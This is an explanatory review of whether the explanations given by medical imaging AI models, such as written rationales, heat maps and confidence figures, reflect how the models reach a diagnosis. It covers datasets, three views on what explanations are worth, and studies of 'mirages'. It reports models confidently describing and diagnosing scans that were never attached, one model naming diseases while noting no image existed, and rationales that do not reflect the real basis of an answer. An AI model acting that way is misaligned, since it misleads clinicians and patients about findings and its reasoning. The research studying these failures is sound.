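# Whether medical imaging models' explanations reflect how they reach a diagnosis

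## How imaging models read a scan and explain their answer

Medical imaging models are computer programs that take a scan, such as a chest X-ray or a CT slice, and return a judgement about disease. Developers train them on large collections of past scans. Until a few years ago, the judgement was usually only a label or a number. Many current models add what looks like a justification, such as a few sentences of reasoning, colours laid over the scan, an outline around a lesion, or a confidence percentage. A model can describe a scan well and still reach its answer in some other way, and the output would look the same. A doctor who reads "yes, there is fluid around the right lung" next to a sentence about where the fluid lies will naturally take that sentence as the reason for the "yes", even though it may not be.

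Researchers have mostly studied this with chest X-rays and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It is often unclear how far their findings apply to CT, pathology slides or closed commercial systems.

### One question, followed through a model

A model might be given a chest X-ray and asked whether it shows a pleural effusion, which is fluid in the thin space between the lung and the chest wall. When the patient stands, the fluid sinks and fills in the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs (the costophrenic angle), often showing a curved upper edge.

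The program that receives this question is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. MedGemma, a family of open-weight medical models from Google, is the example here because the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes its parts. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's image encoder (*MedGemma vs GPT-4*, 2025), so people outside the company cannot describe that model in the same detail.

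An image encoder, a neural network that turns pixels into lists of numbers, processes the X-ray first. MedGemma's encoder has about 400 million parameters and takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the steps for Gemma 3, the general-purpose model on which Google built MedGemma. The encoder divides the image into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Averaging over neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 visual tokens. A token is the unit a language model works on; in text, it is a word or a piece of one. Each visual token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, about 2.5 centimetres across on a film 40 centimetres wide. That is large compared with a slightly blunted costophrenic angle, but the encoder has already passed information between patches, so a token can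 carry detail from well outside its own square.

Next comes projection. The encoder's numbers are in the wrong format for a language model, and a small extra component converts them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper behind the general-purpose model LLaVA, writes the step as

$$Z_v = g(X_v), \qquad H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

where $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $Z_v$ the features that come out of it, and $W$ a matrix of numbers learned in training. The result, $H_v$, is a sequence of visual tokens, each a list of numbers exactly as long as the list that stands for a word. In the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma that length is 2,560. After projection, a piece of rib and the word "effusion" are the same kind of object for the purposes of the computation. In LLaVA the visual tokens go in front of the typed question, as a prefix, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats this arrangement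 of encoder, projector and language model as a minimal template for the field.

The number of tokens used for an image varies widely between models. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found that attaching a small radiograph added 66 tokens to the prompt for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-32B, 259 for MedGemma 1.5, and 578 for LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA. A CT goes in as a stack of images. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) caps the stack at 85 slices, or 21,760 visual tokens for one question. Gemma 4 12B is an exception to the template. It feeds patches of pixels to the language model without a separate encoder, and *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compares it with more conventional designs.

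The language model now produces text, one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token,

$$p(y_t \mid v, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $v$ is the visual tokens, $q$ the question, and $y_1$ to $y_{t-1}$ everything the model has generated so far. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on automatic chest X-ray reports, describes the same rule. If the prompt asks for reasoning first, the output might run: "The right costophrenic angle is blunted, with a curved upper border. Yes." The first sentence is the rationale and the last word is the answer.

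The formula allows the model to use the image tokens, the question and the rationale when it generates "Yes", and any of them could have decided the answer. The design doesn't require the answer to depend on the rationale, or the rationale to depend on the image.

An older kind of model, the image classifier, doesn't have this ambiguity because it gives no reasons for its answers. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers that take a chest X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels and return a probability for each of 14 observations, including pleural effusion. For the X-ray above, such a classifier might return 0.91 for pleural effusion. Anyone who wants to know why has to work out an explanation afterwards, whereas a vision-language model writes its own in good English.

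### Where the labels and the language come from

The good English in the models' explanations comes from radiology reports, the texts that radiologists write after reading a scan. Two of the three datasets common in this field are based on these reports.

MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 chest X-rays with their reports from one Boston hospital. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) added labels for 14 categories. CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, holds 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, labelled for the same 14 categories. VQA-RAD holds 3,515 questions and answers about 315 images of the head, chest and abdomen.

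In the two large collections, software labelled hundreds of thousands of images using the radiologists' reports. The program that Irvin and colleagues wrote searches the report's summary for phrases that name a finding, applies rules to decide whether each mention is positive, negative or uncertain, and then combines the mentions into one label. A finding that the report never mentions stays blank. The phrase "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air around the lung) should count as uncertain, but a rule that looked only for "exclude" would label it negative. Labelling software also misses some hedges. One of the sample reports in Johnson and colleagues' paper includes the sentence "If any, there is a small right pleural effusion", but the finding is labelled positive rather than uncertain.

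A label that a program extracts from a radiologist's report records the program's reading of that report, which can differ from what the image shows. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) examines this difference. For CheXpert's test set of 500 studies, however, five radiologists labelled the images themselves. For VQA-RAD, 15 clinical trainees wrote the questions and answers while seeing captions that gave some of the findings (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018, *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*).

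Models also learn how to write from radiologists' reports. MedGemma's training data included 231,483 examples from MIMIC-CXR, which pairs images with free-text reports. This kind of training favours text that resembles what a radiologist would have written about a similar image, so the fluency of a rationale is very weak evidence about how the model reached its answer.

### Four kinds of explanation

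The rationale is the reasoning a model writes before or after its answer. Reasoning written before the answer is usually called a "chain of thought". *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) quotes a short rationale from LLaVA-Med: "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If a model answers "Yes" and is then asked to explain, its rationale cannot have influenced the answer, because each token depends only on what precedes it. The rationale may still describe the true cause of the answer.

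A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of the scan said to have influenced the answer. The colours come from an attribution method, which divides a model's output among the parts of its input. For the effusion, one would hope to see red at the lower corner of the lung.

A segmentation outline marks which pixels belong to an organ or a lesion. A bounding box marks the area more roughly, with a rectangle. MedGemma 1.5 can place these boxes around anatomical structures on chest X-rays. People tend to read too much into outlines. An accurate outline around fluid shows that the model can locate fluid, but not whether it used that area to reach its answer.

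The last kind is the confidence statement. It may be part of the text ("I am 90% certain") or the probability that the model assigned to the word "Yes", the measure Lotfinia and colleagues use. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 90% confidence, about nine in ten are right. A confidence statement helps the reader judge how much weight to put on the diagnosis, but it gives no reason for the diagnosis.

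### Faithful, convincing, correct

An explanation can be good in several ways, and it can have one of these qualities without the others. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two of them for programs that process language. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The distinction applies to models that read scans with little change.

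Medicine needs a third term, "clinically correct", for an explanation whose stated findings are present in the scan. A model can correctly answer "Yes" to the effusion question and still give a clinically incorrect explanation, such as one that describes fluid on the wrong side.

An explanation can be correct but unfaithful, as an invented case shows. A chest X-ray shows fluid at the right base, and a model is asked whether the patient has an effusion. The model writes that the right costophrenic angle is blunted and answers "Yes". A radiologist agrees with both the description and the answer. But the patient already has a chest drain, a tube that lets such fluid out, and drains and effusions tended to appear together in the training images. Erasing the drain from the image changes the answer to "No", while restoring the angle to its normal sharp shape and leaving the drain in place doesn't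 change the answer. The model based its answer on the drain rather than the blunted angle. It will do badly on patients with untreated effusions, who are the ones a doctor most needs to find.

A second invented example shows the reverse failure. The model writes that there is fluid at the left base and answers "Yes". Editing the shadow there to look like normal lung changes the answer to "No", while edits elsewhere have no effect. The explanation is faithful because the shadow did determine the answer, but it is wrong because the shadow is a patch of collapsed lung. This failure is easier to tolerate than the first because the explanation directs the radiologist to the area the model misread.

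The two cases also show why asking experts to grade explanations cannot settle whether they are faithful. The radiologist would pass the first and fail the second. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. People's ratings measure plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg see the same defect in comparing explanations with reference answers, since an explanation of a wrong prediction should be as faithful as an explanation of a right one. They are just as wary of the argument that an explanation must be faithful if it helps its users. They give the example of a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with those highlights, even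 though the highlights are designed to have no connection with how the system decided.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find some input on which it is wrong about what the model did. If a single counterexample were enough to reject an explanation, none would count as faithful. They therefore want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, tasks, or kinds of input. For example, a rationale might describe the model's reasoning well for large effusions but poorly for faint ones.

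### Two links, and how each can break

A rationale that comes before the answer implies that the scan led to the reasoning and the reasoning led to the answer. These two causal links need separate tests.

Suppose a model's rationale affects its answer but doesn't depend on the scan. When asked about an effusion, the model writes "the costophrenic angle is blunted" for almost any chest X-ray, because that phrase often appears with "effusion" in the reports it learned from. It then bases its answer on the phrase, so changing "blunted" to "sharp" in the rationale changes the answer from "Yes" to "No". A test that checks only whether the rationale affects the answer would miss the problem.

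When the second link, from the rationale to the answer, is broken, the rationale describes the scan accurately but the answer isn't based on it. The answer may instead come directly from the image tokens or from the wording of the question. Sometimes the mismatch is visible, as when a model describes two clear lung bases and then answers "Yes" to a question about whether they are abnormal. More often the rationale and the answer agree, and the broken link goes unnoticed until someone changes the rationale and finds that the answer stays the same.

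Work on general-purpose models describes similar breaks. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may reach the right answer through steps that do not match the image, or reason in line with the image but get the answer wrong. The paper calls the match between steps and image "visual faithfulness", which covers only the first link, from image to reasoning steps, and differs from what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by "faithfulness". *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) further divides failures on the image side into those where the model ignores the relevant region and guesses, and those where it attends to the right region but generates an explanation that conflicts with what is there.

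Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on the scan by keeping the question fixed and changing the image. Lotfinia and colleagues swap in another patient's X-ray or black out the region that a radiologist marked. Their prompt asks only for Yes or No, so the model writes no rationale and the test covers the whole route from scan to answer. To test whether the answer depends on the rationale, researchers can keep the scan fixed and change the reasoning. Bhowal and colleagues treat the rationale as a mediator, the term in causal analysis for a step through which one thing affects another. They alter one clinical detail in the model's rationale, such as the side or the severity, and check whether the answer changes to the one the altered text implies. In the stronger version of their test, they put the altered text in place of the model's own earlier words and let the model continue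 from there. Open-weight systems allow this level of control over the input, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from them.

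## Three views of what a model's explanation is worth

People who write about medical AI hold three views on whether a hospital should mind if tests show that a model's explanation is unfaithful. On the validation view, hospitals should test how well a model performs and should not rely on its explanations of single cases. On the causal view, an explanation is worth having if the model's decision depends on it. Developers may have built the model to decide that way, or experiments may show that the answer changes with the explanation. On the checking view, an explanation is worth having if it helps a doctor check the answer against the scan, even if the model reached that answer another way.

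Most of the arguments were about image classifiers and risk scores, and about "post-hoc" explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the model has given its output. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes these as attempts to reverse-engineer a model's reasons from its record of inputs and outputs. A written rationale that comes before the answer is different, because the same model produces both and the rationale can affect the answer. Some of the arguments apply unchanged to written rationales, and others need revision.

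### Validate the model, and set single-case explanations aside

The validation view rejects the popular demand that medical AI be explainable. The American Medical Association, for example, wants AI tools designed for transparency and explainability, as *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) notes. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam opposed this kind of demand in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Holm disagrees with them but states their position precisely in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023): a clinician is justified in using a device's output if the device has passed the tests of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices.

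1. Doctors may use a treatment that good trials have shown to be safe and effective, even if nobody knows how it works.
2. Researchers can test a diagnostic model to the same standard.
3. An explanation of a single case gives the doctor no good reason to believe that particular answer.
4. So doctors may use a validated model without explanations, and should not let an explanation decide whether they believe it.

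The first premise rests on the comparison with drugs. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists didn't work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without an agreed explanation of why it works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) argues that such cases are the norm. It cites estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, and points out that doctors make some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well.

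For the third premise, Ghassemi and colleagues point to what Holm calls the interpretability gap. Suppose a heat map colours the lower right corner of the chest red. The map doesn't show which feature of that corner influenced the model's output. A radiologist who sees a blunted costophrenic angle there will tend to assume the model responded to it too, when it may have responded to a drain in the same area. Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanations as a way for developers to study a model's general behaviour, but they object to using them to justify trusting its answer about a particular patient.

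Holm suggests that text could narrow the gap by stating which features of the highlighted area influenced the model's diagnosis. Vision-language models now produce such text, but it narrows the gap only if it accurately reflects how the model reached its diagnosis. Otherwise, the doctor has a second, more persuasive explanation to interpret.

The best objection to the comparison with drugs is that AI is more like a radiography machine, as Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Only specialists may operate these machines, because the operator has to understand the device well enough to control the ways it can fail. Unlike pills, AI models can lose reliability when the incoming data change, and they can rely on correlations that have nothing to do with the disease. Clinical trials are a weak safeguard against this, since they often enrol unrepresentative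 patients and go out of date. Cinà and colleagues also see no need to choose between testing and explanations. They think thorough testing should be the default whether or not a model's output comes with an explanation, and that explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

Some worry that a model could pass validation without detecting the disease itself. For example, a hypothetical model that detects effusions by looking for chest drains would pass if most patients with effusions in the test hospitals already had drains. An explanation that mentioned the drains would reveal the problem.

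The model's explanation mentioned the costophrenic angle and would have reassured everyone, which weakens this reply to the validation view. Better validation would have exposed the fault by testing patients without drains as a separate group. In its position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), the European Society for Organ Transplantation similarly says that trust should rest on performance and that developers should report results for each clinically relevant subgroup. The society is also open to explanations, and says that methods for finding the most influential inputs have shown promise in predicting transplant outcomes. Cinà and colleagues concede that the case against single-case explanations is strongest for images. A doctor can judge whether a blood glucose value is a sensible reason for a prediction, but a pixel has no meaning of its own.

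Holm raises a different objection, based on patients' right to take part in decisions. Suppose a validated system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. The patient will want to know why this is better than the alternatives, and "the system is usually right" is a poor answer. This objection seems to me to apply much more to treatment advice than to a question such as whether fluid is present, and Holm allows that validated accuracy may sometimes be enough. The 2025 defence of the validation view covers only systems that leave a clinician in charge, and it accepts that fairness and fundamental rights rule out opaque systems that act alone.

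### Make the decision depend on the explanation, or test whether it does

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that post-hoc explanations deserve little trust but concludes that developers should build models people can understand instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones.

1. In a high-stakes decision, people need to know what a model's answer was based on.
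2. A separate explanation cannot match the model everywhere. If it did, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
3. Users cannot tell where the mismatches are, so they cannot safely trust the explanation in any given case.
4. Models that compute their answers from understandable steps avoid the problem, and they need not be less accurate. Developers should therefore use them for high-stakes decisions.

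Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time, and so is wrong in one case in ten. Even perfect agreement would not be enough, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a race-based model could closely imitate the scores of a program that used only age and criminal history. Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" and keep the word "explanation" for accounts of what the model computes.

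Another problem with saliency maps is that they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". Researchers hide this problem when they publish only the map for the correct label.

The second step of Rudin's argument doesn't apply directly to a rationale that a vision-language model writes before answering, because the model writes it itself, rather than something else imitating the model. But the rationale still doesn't meet Rudin's standard, since nothing in the design forces the answer to depend on it. Concept bottleneck models come closer to that standard. They first score findings that a doctor would recognise, then compute the diagnosis from those scores.

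Researchers who run intervention tests accept an explanation as faithful if experiments support it, even if the model's design doesn't guarantee it. Bhowal and colleagues, for example, run such experiments by editing rationales. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a classifier that correctly detects a tumour in two brain scans. An explanation tool called ReX shows that the classifier used an area that mostly overlaps the tumour in one scan, but the patient's eyeball in the other. The eyeball caused the classifier's answer even though it plays no part in causing the tumour. Because both answers were correct, measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

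Other researchers intervene inside the model. *Beyond Explainability*, a blog post on radiology AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed a language model's internal representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The model then shifted to a diagnosis of biliary disease and suggested asking about appetite instead of vision. The case used only text, but the post recommends the same approach for radiology. Positive results like this show that an internal feature matters to a diagnosis, but they would support a written rationale only if it named that feature.

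Recent reviews of medical imaging criticize current methods much as proponents of the causal view do. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) describes post-hoc explanations as unstable and only loosely matched to the model's logic, and warns that they can add uncertainty. Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, caution that a heat map alone doesn't prove causal reasoning or safety.

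One objection is that Rudin asks for too much. Holm compares explanations with the ideal gas law, which explains a good deal about how gases behave even though it falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. An explanation of a model could likewise be inexact and still be informative, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. I think this answers the claim that a post-hoc explanation is worthless because it "must be wrong", but not the worry that an explanation may be wrong in a particular case. Engineers know that the gas law fails at high pressure and low temperature, but nobody has a comparable guide to where a model's explanations fail. Holm accepts that explanation methods don't yet meet the standard of validated scientific models. Intervention tests are one way to measure how far short they fall, though a test on a thousand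 scans gives only a probability that the explanation of the next scan is faithful.

The harder objection for images is that interpretable models may be less accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but the evidence comes mostly from structured data, such as tables of ages and prior arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, for example, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and understanding the results helped the team correct the data. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning made large gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing those gains. If they can't do so for chest X-rays, hospitals that insist on interpretable models will miss some disease that an opaque model would have found, and a defender of the validation view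 would think interpretability isn't worth those missed cases.

### Give the doctor something to check

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) think both sides focus on the wrong property. They consider faithfulness "largely irrelevant" for a single decision. They want complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either alone, and they argue that explanations deliver it only by helping people verify answers.

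1. A person with a model's advice can beat both the model and their own unaided judgement only by telling some of its right answers from its wrong ones.
2. An explanation helps with this if it makes checking the answer easier than solving the problem from scratch.
3. An explanation can do that whether or not it describes how the model reached the answer.
4. So the value of an explanation in a single decision depends on whether it helps the person check the answer.

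Their main example is a maze. A model predicts that there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and highlights one. Finding a route may take a long search, but following the highlighted one with a finger takes seconds, and it doesn't matter how the model found it. This check can confirm the model's answer but can't refute it, because if the highlighted route runs through a wall, there may still be another that doesn't. If the model instead has to identify the nearest of three exits, a route to its chosen exit proves little, and Fok and Weld suggest that people would need to see the shortest routes to all three.

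The gain from checking is easy to calculate in the ideal case. Let $a$ be the share of cases the model gets right and $h$ the share the person gets right alone. If the person recognises every correct answer from the model and solves the remaining cases unaided, then

$$\text{accuracy together} = a + (1-a)\,h$$

Fok and Weld imagine a model that is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with it, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%. Even a model this inaccurate helps a little if its correct answers are easy to recognise. With a model at 90% and a doctor at 80%, the same calculation gives 98%. This assumes the doctor is as accurate on the cases the model gets wrong as on the others. But a faint effusion, for example, is likely to be hard for both, so a real pair would gain less.

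On a chest X-ray, the statement "the right costophrenic angle is blunted" works a little like the highlighted route, because the radiologist knows where to look and what to look for. The benefit could be greater for a small nodule in a stack of 85 CT slices, where finding it takes much longer than confirming it. A negative answer such as "no nodule" is harder to check because it doesn't point to a location, so the radiologist has to search the whole scan to confirm it.

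Defenders of this position often compare models with human experts. Fok and Weld cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's idea that people often solve problems by fast intuition and justify the answer afterwards by slower reasoning. A radiologist may recognise an effusion at a glance and only then mention the blunted angle. Colleagues accept the reason because they can check the angle themselves. Hatherley and colleagues argue that medicine already relies on such explanations from doctors, which can also be biased or breed overconfidence, and see no reason to hold a model's post-hoc explanations to a higher standard.

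Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison in a footnote. A manager might turn down an upgrade to the company's computer systems, citing the budget, when the real worry is that the upgrade would change the manager's own job. Lack of money may be a good reason to refuse, but the manager would still refuse if money became available, so the stated reason is a poor basis for planning. Similarly, a radiologist can confirm that the drain-detecting model's statement about the angle is true, but the statement doesn't help predict what the model will do with the next patient.

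Fok and Weld can reply that they are talking about one decision at a time. They agree that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging a model or predicting how well it will generalise. Hatherley and colleagues cannot use this reply so easily, because they also claim that post-hoc explanations improve "functional understanding", meaning the ability to predict how a model's output will change when its input changes. That benefit requires some faithfulness. A doctor who took the statement about the angle at face value would wrongly expect a sharp angle to change the answer to "No".

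Fok and Weld themselves raise the most serious objection, listing medical applications among the tasks where explanations usually don't allow verification. A wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. If the explanation is wrong, the answer may still be right, so the doctor has to start again and saves no time. Imaging may be better placed than most of medicine, since the evidence for many findings is visible in the image, whereas a patient's risk of dying next year can't be seen. Checking also doesn't have to be complete. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of a route through a maze would still help, because the rest would be easy to find. But the explanations that are easiest to check may be the ones radiologists need least, since a radiologist who can confirm an effusion in two seconds could probably have found it in four without help.

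### The questions of fact that divide them

Almost everyone in this debate wants models tested before doctors use them, but they disagree about what an explanation adds. Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much explanation a patient is owed. Much of the rest depends on facts that researchers can establish.

1. Does the answer change when the scan changes? If a model gives much the same answers without the scan, its descriptions of the scan cannot be its reasons. That would support the validation view's insistence on testing the model instead of reading its explanations. If the answer does follow the scan, the causal view still needs to know whether it follows the rationale.
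2. Does the answer change when someone alters the written reasoning? Consistent changes in the right direction would give the causal view grounds to accept rationales from ordinary vision-language models. If the answer usually stays put, a rationale can be useful only as something to check.
3. Do heat maps mark the areas that determined the answer? The causal view could accept those that pass intervention tests. Maps that look equally convincing when they are wrong would bear out Ghassemi and colleagues' warning about single cases.
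4. Does training on radiology reports make explanations more accurate, or mostly more fluent? The checking view needs statements that a radiologist can find to be true or false on the scan. Fluency without accuracy would make errors harder to notice, which favours the validation view.
5. Is the model's stated confidence well calibrated? If a percentage reliably separates the safer answers from the riskier ones, doctors may not need a written explanation to decide which to double-check. This would help the validation view, since researchers can test calibration without knowing how the model works.
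6. Can a model decide through findings that doctors recognise without becoming less accurate? If so, Rudin's case extends to medical images. A large loss of accuracy would favour validated opaque models.
7. Do doctors catch more of a model's mistakes when they see its explanations than when they see only its answers? The checking view predicts that they will if the explanations are easy to verify, even when they are unfaithful. If only faithful explanations help, the causal view gains, and if none do, the validation view does. Researchers have seldom asked: among the 24 imaging studies that Fahad and colleagues reviewed, they count one that evaluated explanations with clinicians at the centre.

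## Whether the answer depends on the scan

If the scan didn't affect a model's answer, the model's description of the scan can't be the reason for that answer. Researchers have tested whether the scan affects the answer by removing it, replacing it with another patient's, and covering or erasing the part that shows the disease. Removing the scan is the simplest of these tests, but its results are the easiest to misread.

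### Answers without a scan

For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, called Phantom-0, and sent them to models with no image attached. The questions cover 20 categories, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs and licence plates. The models were leading commercial systems of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they described the non-existent image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. For example, when asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 reported clear lungs and a normal heart. When the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

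Newer models differ widely in how readily they diagnose without an image. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, told Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and usually added the patient's age, sex and race. GPT-5.4 named diseases for all 36 combinations of patient and image type, Claude did so for six, and Gemini almost always declined. For a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 attempts, but when Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", it declined every time. In 62 of the 94 melanoma answers, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that there was no image but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. One of its chest X-ray diagnoses read "Sarcoidosis (suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern)", which may be one of the more faithful explanations in this literature because it includes demographics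 as a basis for the diagnosis.

Mirages can also be correct. To see how often, Asadi and colleagues ran four frontier models (the most capable of their time) on six standard benchmarks with and without the images, and calculated

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

GPT-5.1, for example, correctly answered 43.8% of the 1,042 microscopy questions in the MicroVQA benchmark without images and 61.5% with them. It therefore kept 71% of its accuracy without the images, which is its mirage score. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, and the medical ones were near the top. However, the score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so a model with 75% accuracy with images would have a mirage score of 67% even if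 it only guessed without them.

Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. Without seeing any X-rays, the model beat all the frontier models in the comparison on the held-out test questions, and it beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

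Benchmark designers often look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This seems to miss many of them. On all three benchmarks tested, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told the image was missing than when the image was removed without mention. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has a cautious "guessing mode" and a "mirage mode" that exploits hidden patterns in the questions. The evidence for two modes is indirect, and the guessing prompt also asked for written reasons, which may have contributed to the drop in accuracy.

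Their remedy, B-Clean, runs every candidate model without images and deletes each question that any of them gets right. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is worse than random guessing among five options. This is probably because B-Clean keeps the questions whose wording leads all the models to a wrong answer. It also deletes questions that a model got right by luck or would have answered from the image if given one. Asadi and colleagues therefore say the cleaned scores are good only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

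### Why training allows it

Ordinary training gives a model surprisingly little reason to look. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images. Training minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the correct answers. The two models' losses differ by

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

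where $Q$ is the question, $V$ the image, $A$ the answer, and $H$ the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The right-hand side is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose that "Yes" is the correct answer to nine in ten of the effusion questions in the training set. The uncertainty before looking is then 0.47 bits, and a perfect reading of every X-ray can't improve the loss by more than that. With equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers it could improve by a full bit.

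Ordinary training sets also contain no missing or mismatched images, so models don't learn to decline. When Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on correctly matched images and questions, its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 45% to 96%. Adding blank and wrong images to the training data, with "I can't answer" as the target, lowered the rate to 6%, but the model then refused 22% of valid images, up from under 2%. The full training method lowered the mirage rate in all ten open-weight models they tried, from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages came from wrong images of the right kind, and chest X-rays were among the hardest cases. A hospital would also find a mix-up between two patients' X-rays the hardest error to notice.

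### What a missing scan cannot show

None of this proves that a model ignores a scan when it has one. A radiologist who hears that a breathless patient has been sent for an X-ray might guess "effusion" before seeing the film, then give the same answer afterwards because the film shows fluid. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim models never use images.

Lotfinia and colleagues' results show that removing the X-ray can be a misleading test. Given real X-rays, the open-weight Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B both changed their answers in line with the image. Without an X-ray, Gemma declined every question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen kept 64% of its correct answers. That difference alone would suggest that Gemma looks at X-rays and Qwen mostly doesn't. Replacing the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat is no better. Both models, and MedGemma,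 then said "No" to every such question they answered, so their accuracy was the share of those questions for which "No" was correct.

The same difficulty affects attempts to detect mirages from a model's internal activations. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied how two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, answered questions with the images present. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, it expressed uncertainty or said it needed the image. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the activations, to tell the two apart. To keep the probes from relying on the topic, they paired responses to slightly reworded versions of the same question about the same image.

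On VQA-RAD, probes of this kind were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen. A classifier that used only the words of the response was right 62% and 59% of the time, so the activations contain information that the text doesn't. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 97% and 96%, but these scores are less impressive than they sound because the labels also came from comparing the two conditions.

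Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from clues in the text, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. To measure the clues, they calculate how much the question raises the probability of the correct answer $a^*$ compared with a bare prompt such as "What is the answer?":

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\varnothing)$$

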